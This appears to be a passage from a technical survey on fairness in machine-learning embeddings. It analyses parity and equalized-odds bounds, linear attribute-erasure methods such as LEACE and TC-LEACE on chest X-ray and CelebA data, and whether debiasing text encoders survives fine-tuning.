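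Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give a sufficient condition for limiting the parity gap of a linear yes-or-no head. Such a head can also be used to classify sex, by guessing that everyone it recommends is a man and everyone else is a woman. If there are as many men as women, and the head recommends a share p₁ of the men and p₀ of the women, this guess is right in a share ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀) of cases. So if no linear rule with a threshold can identify sex with more than ½ + ε accuracy, no linear yes-or-no head can have a parity gap above 2ε. (They state the bound as 4ε because they add the gaps for "yes" and "no".) The numbers of men and women need to be equal only overall, not within each profession.

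The condition applies to the most accurate linear rule, which logistic regression does not necessarily find. In the example with the extreme values, logistic regression would miss a rule that is right 90 percent of the time. That rule has ε = 0.40, which allows exactly the gap of 0.80. So a supplier who reports that a logistic regression performs at chance has not established the bound.

With more than two classes, even this protection fails. Suppose the agency sorts the people in the four-point example into four occupations. Its head gives the occupations the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), computes each person's score for each occupation and picks the highest. Everyone is assigned the occupation whose weights match their own embedding, so all the men go to the first and third occupations and all the women to the second and fourth. Each score is linear and has the same average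 for both sexes, but picking the highest score is not linear, so the predicted occupation reveals each person's sex.

Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to hide gender in BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies, then tested how much predictions made from those embeddings still revealed it. They trained ordinary yes-or-no heads on 15 random pairs of professions, and the predictions revealed little about gender. Predictions from yes-or-no heads deliberately trained to reveal gender revealed somewhat more, and when such heads had four to eight possible answers, they recovered gender almost perfectly. The experiment shows that a linear edit cannot stop a customer who wants to discriminate, but not that an ordinary head trained to predict 28 professions would also reveal gender.

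### What parity costs when base rates differ

Demographic parity also limits accuracy because a single recommendation rate cannot match two different base rates, as with the attractiveness labels in CelebA. Zhao and Gordon prove in general that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the sum is at least 0.4, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.2 or more.

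If 100 men and 100 women apply and the hospital recommends 40 of each, the best it can do is recommend 40 of the 60 qualified men, all 20 qualified women, and 20 unqualified women. Both groups then have an error rate of 0.2. The true positive rate is 0.67 for men and 1 for women, and the false positive rate is 0 for men and 0.25 for women, so this is also an example of parity without equalized odds.

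The limit gives both groups equal weight regardless of their size, but average accuracy gives the larger group more weight. If 90 percent of applicants were men, the hospital could recommend 60 percent of each group, make no errors about men and be wrong about 40 percent of the women. Its overall error rate would be only 4 percent. A supplier who reports one accuracy figure for everyone could easily miss the errors about women.

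Allowing a parity gap lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates by the size of the gap. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2 and a parity gap of 0.1, the error rates must sum to at least 0.3. A similar limit applies to the embeddings, where the sum is at least the base-rate difference minus the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings. The more information about sex a supplier removes, the smaller this distance becomes and the higher the minimum sum of the error rates.

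Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, a set of records from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women did, a difference of 0.197. They trained a network against an adversary built to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the weight on the adversary. The last column of the table gives the lower bound that follows from the theorem.

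| Weight on adversary | Overall error | Parity gap | Sum of the groups' errors | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

The network's error was always well above the theorem's floor, so it could close most of its parity gap while losing less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. The floor barely moved at the highest weight, so the jump in error there comes from pushing the training too hard. The theorem severely constrains a head that could otherwise be nearly perfect, but it constrains the mediocre predictors common in hiring or lending much less. It also measures error against the recorded labels, so if the base rates differ because recruiters marked women down, some of the predictions counted as errors are correcting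 the recruiters' bias.

Removing the attribute can help with a different aim, equal error rates in both groups. Zhao and Gordon bound the difference in error rates by the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' embeddings, and how much the best decision rule for men differs from the best rule for women. An edit can shrink only the distance between the embeddings. On Adult, the difference in error rates was 0.115 without the adversary and never fell below 0.106 with it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends equal error rates and equalized odds as alternatives to parity, because neither rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ.

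### One embedding for many populations and tasks

The independence argument assumes that the customer's applicants come from the population in which the embedding is independent of the attribute. Lechner and colleagues show that without this assumption, an embedding can guarantee parity only if it is the same for everyone, which makes it useless. Any head that accepts some people and rejects others must either accept some men and reject some women, or the reverse. In a population of only those men and women, the parity gap is 1.

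They illustrate the danger with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, whose embeddings a bank branch then uses for 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The change in proportions is harmless by itself, because independence depends on whether the distribution is the same among men and women, not on how many there are of each. But it does matter who applies within each group. If an advertisement attracts unusually experienced men and unusually inexperienced women, experience will predict sex among the applicants even if it doesn't in general.

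A moderate shift in the population creates only a moderate gap between the sexes. For example, if the applicants' embeddings differ from the original population's by a total variation distance of at most 0.05 within each sex, an embedding that was independent of sex in the original population can produce a gap of at most 0.10.

Equalized odds is hard to guarantee even when the population stays the same, because it depends on the task. Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no embedding can both allow a perfect head for each task and guarantee that every possible head satisfies equalized odds for both, because each task's perfect head could also be used for the other task. Suppose 60 percent of men and 20 percent of women are qualified for nursing, while half of each sex will stay longer than a year, regardless of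 qualification. If the bank used the hospital's perfect head to predict who will stay, it would select 60 percent of the men who would stay and 20 percent of the women who would.

A bank that wants good predictions would train its own head, which would be perfect and have no gap. The theorem covers customers who may choose any head, including a discriminatory one. Lechner and colleagues distinguish such malicious customers from ones who only want accuracy, but still call the search for fair all-purpose embeddings "basically a futile effort". That overstates their results, which rule out a guarantee but leave open how large the gaps are when ordinary customers train ordinary heads.

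### Leakage and gaps across eight methods

Shen and colleagues tested this with eight ways of training a classifier, using two datasets. The first was the tweets labelled by mood and dialect, with 80 percent of the happy training tweets in African American English and equal numbers of every combination of mood and dialect in the test set. The second was BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies. Leakage is the accuracy of a neural probe on the last hidden layer. The gap is the root-mean-square difference in true positive rates, as before.

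| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 0.388 | 98.0% | 0.149 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 0.144 | 97.6% | 0.114 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 0.096 | 88.6% | 0.094 |
| Resampling the data | 88.4% | 0.094 | 98.0% | 0.105 |
| Reweighting the data | 85.7% | 0.099 | 97.2% | 0.116 |
| Attribute given to the model, balanced training | 100% | 0.099 | 100% | 0.096 |
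| Contrastive, mixing the groups overall | 54.2% | 0.119 | 76.3% | 0.157 |
| Contrastive, mixing the groups within each label | 80.1% | 0.159 | 84.9% | 0.148 |

Shen and colleagues developed the two contrastive methods, which pull together embeddings with the same task label and mix those of different groups. The version that mixes the groups overall had by far the lowest leakage on both datasets, but its gap on the biographies was slightly larger than that of ordinary training. Another method gives the model each person's group directly and relies on balanced training to stop it from learning a spurious connection between group and label. This method leaks the group completely, but it was among the fairest methods and was the most accurate one on both datasets. Resampling cut the gap on tweets by three-quarters without reducing leakage.

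Across methods, the correlation between low leakage and small gaps was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. These figures are weak evidence because Shen and colleagues fitted normal distributions to five runs of each method and drew 20,000 artificial points from each family of methods, which adds no information beyond the eight rows above. One of the eight methods also leaks the attribute by design, and only INLP edits embeddings after training.

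The results also don't conflict with the independence argument, because none of the methods achieved independence, and independence doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates. The table does show that, at the levels of leakage these methods reached, one cannot infer how fair a head is from how much its embedding leaks. A head may not use the dialect information in its embedding, or it may rely heavily on the little that is left.

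### Removing an attribute overall or within each task label

He et al. prove that when the attribute and the task label are associated, a linear edit cannot remove the attribute both overall and among people with the same label and still be useful. Removal among people with the same label is relevant to equalized odds because that criterion compares those people.

Their motivating case is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Some of the X-rays show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Let y be 1 for patients with pneumothorax and a be 1 for patients with a tube. The covariance between the embedding and the attribute splits into three parts:

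Cov(z, a) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

- q is the share of patients with pneumothorax.
- c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between embedding and tube among patients without and with pneumothorax.
- ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of patients with a tube in those two groups.
- m₀ and m₁ are the two groups' average embeddings.

LEACE makes the left-hand side zero. Removing the attribute within each diagnosis makes c₀ and c₁ zero. If an edit did both, the last term would have to be zero too, so either tubes are equally common with and without pneumothorax, or m₁ = m₀. If m₁ = m₀, no linear head can detect pneumothorax from the embedding.

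Among patients with a tube, 88 percent have pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without one. A perfect score would be 1 for everyone with pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else. It would contain no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, but it would average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for patients without one. LEACE requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups. One way to meet this requirement is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77. Patients with treated pneumothorax then score 0.23, which is much closer to the 0 of healthy patients than to the 1 of patients with untreated pneumothorax. The adjusted score is worse at identifying pneumothorax, and it now differs between patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they have a tube.

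He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which drops the goal of removing the overall covariance between the embedding and the attribute. It uses the LEACE formula but removes the two whitened directions that correspond to c₀ and c₁ instead of the single direction that corresponds to the overall covariance. Among all linear edits that make both c₀ and c₁ zero, it changes the embedding least. The hospital needs the task and attribute labels for the fitting data, but it can then apply the same edit to every patient without either label.

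### The chest-tube study

He and colleagues tested both edits on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a tube, and 1,253 show both. The main encoder was RAD-DINO, which its developers trained on chest X-rays from other sources. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

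| What the model predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE reduced the linear probe's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, and TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the loss, bringing it back to 0.865. As the formula predicts, LEACE lowered the AUROC more for treated pneumothoraces than for untreated ones. In comparisons with patients who had neither condition, the AUROC for treated pneumothoraces fell from 0.949 to 0.614 with LEACE, but only to 0.887 with TC-LEACE. For untreated ones, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808 with LEACE and to 0.854 with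 TC-LEACE.

TC-LEACE did better than LEACE even on untreated patients, who have no chest tube. Its advantage therefore doesn't come merely from leaving in place a known shortcut, in which pneumothorax models detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

A small neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE. It could use non-linear patterns to recover much of the information that LEACE had made inaccessible to linear models. Non-linear probes could likewise still detect the tube after either edit.

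After LEACE edited the embeddings, a probe could still rank patients with tubes above others with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Two common checks would have missed this leak. In the first, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. In the second, the best probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804 among all patients. That is lower than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, which could be misread as evidence that the embeddings add nothing to the diagnosis. The second check would also have rated TC-LEACE as the leakier edit, although the two edits leaked about equally within each diagnosis.

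The study's weak point is that it had only about 100 patients with a tube but no pneumothorax from whom to estimate one of the two directions, in embeddings of 768 numbers. This probably explains why logistic regression did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. The problem largely disappeared when He and colleagues fitted the edits on the same embeddings that the hospital would release. Logistic regression then scored 0.56 and 0.53 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.50 and 0.48 after TC-LEACE. Two other encoders gave similar results, with TC-LEACE recovering about three-quarters of the linear loss in each.

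### The CelebA study and a failed hypothesis

A single pair of labels can't show how the effect depends on the strength of the association. He and colleagues therefore used the CelebA photographs, where any of the 40 labels can serve as either the task or the sensitive attribute. They chose 100 pairs in advance, of which 85 had enough images in every combination of labels, and tested four general-purpose image encoders. The strength of association is the difference in the share of positive task labels between people with and without the attribute. It was 0.77 for pneumothorax and chest tubes, but among the 85 pairs it ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was below about 0.11 in two-thirds of them.

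After LEACE, neural probes could still predict the attribute among people with the same task label, with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 depending on the encoder. They kept 91 to 97 percent of their original advantage over guessing. Most of this is due to a known limitation of linear edits, which can leave information that neural probes are able to recover. The part specific to the conflict is smaller. A logistic regression given the task label reached an AUROC of 0.579 on the CLIP encoder, and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

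Before the main experiment, the researchers predicted that TC-LEACE would harm linear heads less than LEACE, on average over all pairs. They measured the harm in comparisons between people who differ in the attribute, where it should occur according to the theory. LEACE lowered the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014 through these comparisons, and TC-LEACE by 0.004 to 0.007. The difference was significant before correction for multiple tests, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.039. After correction for the twelve planned tests, the p-values rose to between 0.056 and 0.109, so the results did not confirm the prediction.

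The benefit depended on how strongly the attribute and the label were associated. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the loss. For the middle third it made almost no difference, and for the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, since it removes two directions instead of one. It seems worth using only when the association is strong. A supplier can judge this in advance by estimating the loss from LEACE with a formula that uses only the unedited embeddings. Across the 85 pairs, the formula predicted that loss with an R² of 0.92 to 0.96.

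### Orthogonalizing chest X-ray embeddings

One edit, meant to remove age, sex and race from embeddings of chest X-rays, increased leakage within each diagnosis. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method, which uses linear regression to predict each coordinate of the embedding from the protected attributes and then subtracts the prediction. It therefore requires the attributes of every new patient.

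Removing the sensitive information worked well by Weber and colleagues' own measures. On embeddings from Google's foundation model for chest X-rays, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. A linear head's average AUROC for diagnoses fell by 1.4 percent, and with another encoder on a second dataset it rose by 1.8 percent. Differences in AUROC between demographic groups shrank in most cases. Weber and colleagues also report that age, sex and race no longer had any influence on the predictions, with coefficients of zero and p-values of one, but this result follows from how linear regression works and is not a finding about the embeddings.

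When He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes, a neural probe became better at telling which patients with the same diagnosis had tubes. Its AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO, and by 0.066 and 0.142 on the other two encoders.

The perfect score from before shows how this happens. With a single two-valued attribute, orthogonalization subtracts each group's average, which is 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the others. A treated pneumothorax then scores 0.12 and an untreated one 0.89, whereas both scored 1 before the edit and were indistinguishable. Because the method uses each patient's true attribute, it adds information about that attribute to the embeddings of patients who share a diagnosis. He and colleagues tested this effect only on an unusually strong association, and it is probably smaller for sex or race. But the probe that Weber and colleagues used could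 not have detected it at any strength, since it looked for the attribute among all patients together.

### From privacy to fairness

The chest-tube study is about privacy. The hospital has permission to share what the X-rays reveal about pneumothorax, but it wants recipients to learn nothing about a patient's treatment beyond what the diagnosis already implies. The study is not concerned with whether the heads discriminate against people with chest tubes, and He and colleagues did not measure equalized odds gaps.

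If the embedding is independent of sex among qualified applicants and also among unqualified ones, every head that uses only the embedding satisfies equalized odds, by the argument from the start of the section applied within each label. TC-LEACE achieves the linear part of this condition. On the fitting data, every linear score has the same average for men and women among qualified applicants, and also among unqualified ones. As with LEACE and demographic parity, this does not guarantee equalized odds for decisions that depend on a threshold, because groups with the same average score can still pass the threshold at different rates.

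It also inherits the dependence of equalized odds on trustworthy labels. In the privacy setting, whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube is information that the recipient may have. In hiring, whatever the label implies about sex may be the old recruiters' prejudice. After TC-LEACE, the embedding's remaining covariance with the attribute is exactly

Cov(z, a) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀)·Cov(z, y),

so an edit fitted on biased verdicts keeps the association between sex and those verdicts in full.

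The same equation limits what one edit can do for two customers. Suppose a supplier wants one embedding to meet the condition for both the hospital's label and the bank's. The equation must then hold for both labels with the same left-hand side. If sex is associated with both labels, the embedding's covariances with the two labels must point in the same direction, so the best linear scores for the two tasks are identical up to scale. If sex is associated with only one label, the left-hand side is zero, and the embedding loses all linear information about that associated label. This linear result is related to Lechner and colleagues' theorem, and it applies even if both customers are honest. A supplier can send everyone the same edit for demographic parity, but for equalized odds it generally needs a different edit for each task.

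## Does debiasing a text encoder survive fine-tuning on a new task?

Most of the methods so far leave the encoder frozen and let each customer train only a head. Many users of text encoders instead fine-tune them, training a copy of the encoder together with a head on their own task. Fine-tuning usually improves accuracy, but it can undo an edit, because the weights below the edit can change and training on the customer's labels can reintroduce the bias into them.

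Suppose the encoder takes two inputs, sex s (1 for men, −1 for women) and experience t, which is independent of sex and has mean 0 and variance 1. It outputs z₁ = s and z₂ = t + a·s, where the weight a starts at zero. The supplier's edit deletes z₁. The bank's labels are biased and equal t + 0.5s. If the encoder is frozen, the bank's head does best by predicting t, which gives men and women the same average score. Fine-tuning lets the bank change a as well. At a = 0, the slope of half the squared error with respect to a is −0.5, so training raises a until it reaches 0.5. The average scores of men and women then differ by 1, as they do in the labels. The edit still deletes z₁, but sex now reaches the head through z₂. If the labels had been fair and equal to t, the slope would have been zero, so a would have stayed at zero and the debiasing would have survived.

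Fine-tuning may also undo debiasing in real networks because training on a new task tends to overwrite what a network learned before. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) warns of this risk.

Whether a supplier should debias the encoder therefore depends on how much of the bias in the finished classifiers comes from it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) define the "bias transfer hypothesis" as the theory that social biases from pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. If it is right, debiasing the encoder once should help every customer.

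### Debiasing on one task, then training on another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa in two stages. They fine-tuned it on one task while penalising bias, then replaced its head and fine-tuned the whole model on another task with no further measures against bias. One penalty discourages the prediction from changing when a word such as "muslim" is deleted from the sentence. The other method uses an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding. Both methods change the encoder's weights and add no separate step to edit its output.

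The table compares this with fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the new task and with fine-tuning it on the earlier task first, without a penalty. Lower numbers mean fairer results.

| Earlier task → new task | Measure of bias | New task only | Earlier task without penalty | Earlier task with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab → other posts from Gab | False positives by group | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
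| Hate speech on Stormfront → Gab | False positives by group | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech on Gab → Stormfront | False positives by group | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxic tweets → another set of toxic tweets | Harmless tweets flagged | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Occupations → coreference | Stereotype gap | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The false positive score uses template sentences that mention social groups, and adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate. The tweets are all in African American English, and Jin and colleagues treat them as harmless. Coreference means working out which person a pronoun refers to. The stereotype gap is the difference in F1 between WinoBias sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them.

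Jin and colleagues conclude that the effects of mitigation transfer. The table supports this, but less strongly than a comparison with the "new task only" column suggests. Between Stormfront and Gab, the score fell by 7.8, but the earlier hate speech training alone accounted for 6.0 of that. The penalty accounted for the other 1.8, less than the spread between runs. The evidence is stronger for news sentences that mention a group and contain no hate. On these, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.0 to 81.2 percent for the model that moved from Gab to Stormfront, with a spread of about one point. The penalty had its largest effect, a drop from 17.7 to 10.0, when both stages used the same kind of data.

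Penalising bias directly on the new hate speech task worked much better than transferring a debiased encoder, with scores between 3.8 and 4.8. On the tweets, though, direct penalties did not help, and the transferred model was the fairest.

Jin and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the benefit lasts. In the penalised encoder, group names have little influence on the prediction, and small changes to the weights barely alter that influence. Fine-tuning therefore brings the bias back slowly, and in their plots the influence stayed small throughout training.

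### Editing the encoder before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues got a much less hopeful result. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios biographies without pronouns and on Wikipedia discussion comments labelled for toxicity. Before fine-tuning, they added noise to the model's word vectors, replaced all its weights with random ones, or, for the biographies, applied SentDebias.

SentDebias, which Liang and colleagues published in 2020, adapts Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection to encoders that represent words in context. It takes real sentences with gendered words, swaps those words, and finds the main directions v₁, v₂ and so on in which gender shows up. It then subtracts the embedding's components along them. Steed and colleagues applied it to word vectors and added a multiplier γ:

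e(h) = h − γ·Σⱼ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ.

The classifier recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones, whatever the value of γ between −50 and 50. Across the 28 occupations, the gender gaps at γ = 50 correlated at 0.96 with those of the unedited model.

Testing a range of γ values is less thorough than it looks. The edit multiplies the component along each vⱼ by 1 − γ, so only γ = 1 removes it completely. At γ = 50 the component is 49 times as large with the opposite sign, and fine-tuning can undo that by rescaling it. A high correlation is also compatible with smaller gaps, since halving every gap would give a correlation of 1. The most important result is that the gaps stayed about the same size at γ = 1 too.

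A model with random initial weights is a better test, because it has no bias from pretraining. After training on the biographies, its gaps still had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so the biographies alone are enough to produce much the same pattern.

Steed and colleagues used regressions to compare the two sources of bias. When the share of women in an occupation's biographies was 10 percent higher, the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates was 6.5 percent higher. A large change in the encoder's association between the occupation and "she" went with a change of only 0.5 percent. The encoder mattered more for the comments than for the biographies. A typical increase in its negative associations with a group raised the false positive rate by 3.7 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for a 10 percent increase in the share of toxic mentions in the training data.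 The regressions reuse the same 28 occupations across many models and templates, so I would trust the rough sizes of the effects more than the significance tests.

When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of gaps hardly changed, so these regressions do not show that correcting the proportions in the data would fix the bias. The share of women seems to be a proxy for other features of how people write about an occupation.

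One of their experiments supports the bias transfer hypothesis. They deleted every mention of identity terms, such as "gay", from the toxicity training data. A model without pretraining then lost its old pattern of bias (correlation 0.09), while the pretrained model kept it (0.93). When the new data don't mention a group, the encoder's old associations still affect the model's predictions.

### How far the two results conflict

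The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Steed and colleagues write that their findings tend to corroborate those of Jin and colleagues, because in both cases fine-tuning overwrites some of what the encoder learned in pretraining. The penalty that Jin and colleagues apply in their first stage is itself a form of fine-tuning.

Jin and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on a labelled task, so the penalty could act on whatever the model used to make its predictions, whereas SentDebias removes a few directions found from gendered words. Steed and colleagues used biographies with the pronouns already removed, and much of the remaining information about sex was in ordinary wording that such directions may miss.

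The tasks differ too. Jin and colleagues clearly succeeded only when transferring between similar tasks with the same kind of bias. Their one pair of dissimilar tasks, occupations and coreference, ended with a larger stereotype gap than plain fine-tuning (9.3 against 8.0). The penalty reduced the gap, but training on occupations first increased it by more. This is close to what Steed and colleagues would predict.

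In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) object to how Steed and colleagues checked that SentDebias had worked. The check has the model fill in a pronoun before an occupation. Because SentDebias changes the pronouns' own vectors, the score improves even if "surgeon" keeps its association with men. SentDebias still did best when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test and had the model predict the occupation from the pronoun. But on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, a linear probe could guess the stereotypical gender of words such as "engineer" almost as well after SentDebias as before. Steed and colleagues' failure is therefore good evidence against a weak edit, but weaker evidence against a thorough one.

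Tokpo and colleagues also compared three ways of debiasing an encoder before fine-tuning, on BERT and ALBERT and with both biographies and toxic comments:

- Counterfactual data augmentation continues pretraining on text in which gendered words have been swapped.
- Context-debias retrains the encoder so that words like "nurse" are at right angles to gendered words.
- SentDebias subtracts the gender directions, in this case from the embedding of the whole text.

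None of them consistently narrowed the gap in true positive rates on its own. Removing or swapping gendered words in the fine-tuning data did narrow it, and swapping them in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data produced the smallest gaps. Steed and colleagues got little from changing the biographies, but they had started from biographies without pronouns, so they had already made part of the change that helped here.

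SentDebias did improve another measure, which is how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gendered words in a biography. A projection just before the head blocks the most direct route from "she" to the prediction, but the model can still learn other routes during fine-tuning, as in the bank's case. The gap in true positive rates remained.

### Can a supplier test the encoder instead of the application?

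A supplier can't try out every future task, so it would be convenient if some measurement of the embeddings predicted bias in applications. The most common one for word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word w, it computes

s(w) = average cosine of w with male words − average cosine of w with female words,

and compares the values for, say, career words and family words. This measures particular associations and is different from leakage.

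Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made more and less biased versions of word vectors and trained a new system on each. They tested coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish, using word2vec and fastText vectors. For coreference, WEAT, which measures bias in the vectors, had a moderate positive correlation with the finished system's bias when they used word2vec. There was no significant correlation with fastText, which also uses parts of words. For English hate speech, the correlation with bias in recall was positive when they had modified the finished vectors and negative when they had modified the text used to train them, so there was no correlation overall. They found no general relationship in Spanish.

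The word vectors were frozen, so forgetting during fine-tuning cannot explain this. Part of the problem was that the two tests measured different things. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications, the correlation was moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that results for contextual encoders also depend on the test data. A measure of the embeddings that had correlated strongly with bias on a task had almost no correlation with it (r² = 0.025) when computed on a different dataset.

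In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on data they had debiased in various ways and measured how easily a probe could learn gender from the embeddings. Their score, compression, is higher when the probe needs fewer examples. They then froze the encoder and trained a new head on the original, biased data.

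| Task and fine-tuning data | Compression | Bias with the first head | Bias with the new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, original data | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupations, balanced by repeating biographies | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupations, balanced by dropping biographies | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations, names and gendered words removed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Coreference, original data | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
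| Coreference, names hidden | 2.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Coreference, gender-swapped copies added | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Coreference, both changes | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

For occupations, the bias is the correlation between a profession's share of women and its gap in true positive rates. For coreference, it is the stereotype gap.

Dropping biographies until each profession had as many men as women looked like the best remedy, with a bias of 0.32. But the bias rose back to 0.70 with a new head, so most of the improvement had been in the old one. Orgad and colleagues got an even lower bias, 0.15, by training only a head on balanced data, on top of a RoBERTa they had not fine-tuned. In coreference, between half and three-quarters of the improvement remained with a new head.

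In occupation prediction, compression was only weakly related to bias with the original heads, but more strongly with the new ones. For the summed gaps in true positive rates, the share of variation it explained rose from 5 to 45 percent. This helps explain Shen and colleagues' result that leakage and fairness hardly correlate. Leakage matters less for the current head than for the next one, which may be trained on worse data. But the evidence is thin, since the occupation results come from only four versions of the training data, repeated with different random seeds. The new head also did the same task as the old one, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to another task.

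### Carrying over knowledge of the attribute

A supplier or customer can also transfer something other than an edit. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, train a small network to predict sex on one dataset and use it to make a classifier fairer on another, which needs no labels for sex. BERT stays frozen throughout. The task classifier minimises

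task loss + β·W(Z_y, Z_a),

where Z_y is a hidden layer of the task classifier, Z_a is a hidden layer of the sex predictor, and W measures how strongly the two depend on each other. To estimate W, a further network compares pairs of hidden layers from the same biography with pairs from biographies matched at random. If the two layers were independent, the two kinds of pairs would look alike.

The method worked about as well with a borrowed predictor as with one trained on the biographies themselves:

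| Source of the sex predictor | Its accuracy on Bias in Bios | Gap in true positive rates | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 0.149 | 82.3% |
| 1 percent of the biographies | 99.0% | 0.110 | 82.4% |
| 8,640 synthetic sentences about emotions | 98.1% | 0.111 | 82.2% |
| 2,700 machine-written descriptions of people | 98.4% | 0.111 | 82.4% |

These biographies contain explicitly gendered words, which makes sex easy to predict. Leteno and colleagues made the transfer harder by deleting such words from the machine-written descriptions. The predictor's accuracy on the biographies then fell to 75 percent on average, varying widely between runs, and the gap was 0.132. When they also trained the predictor to represent the two datasets similarly, its accuracy returned to 98 percent and the gap to 0.113.

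Their theory shows why the predictor's accuracy matters. For a yes-or-no task and two groups of equal size, one of their bounds reduces to

true parity gap ≤ parity gap between the predicted groups + 4·(error rate of the predictor).

An error rate of 2 percent adds 0.08 to the bound, and an error rate of 25 percent adds 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

None of this makes the embeddings fairer. Even in the classifier's hidden layer, a probe could predict sex with 96.5 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent after ordinary training. Raising β to 100 reduced the probe's accuracy to 77.7 percent but widened the gap to 0.121. In the résumé example, the bank could borrow a sex predictor and train a fairer head, much as with DVGE. The agency would then have to do the same for its own task, unless it had an edit that transferred.

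### Newer text encoders

Recent work on text embeddings mostly keeps the encoder frozen because people use the embeddings directly for search and clustering. *The Medium Is Not the Message*, a 2025 paper on document embeddings, applies the LEACE formula to remove unwanted attributes such as a document's source. According to *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), this improved both retrieval and clustering, neither of which involved training a new head. The 2026 paper tests leakage, usefulness and transfer to unseen tasks side by side, and concludes that no single measure establishes success. Both papers study nuisance attributes rather than demographic ones, so they are evidence that the technique can transfer, but not that it makes decisions fairer.

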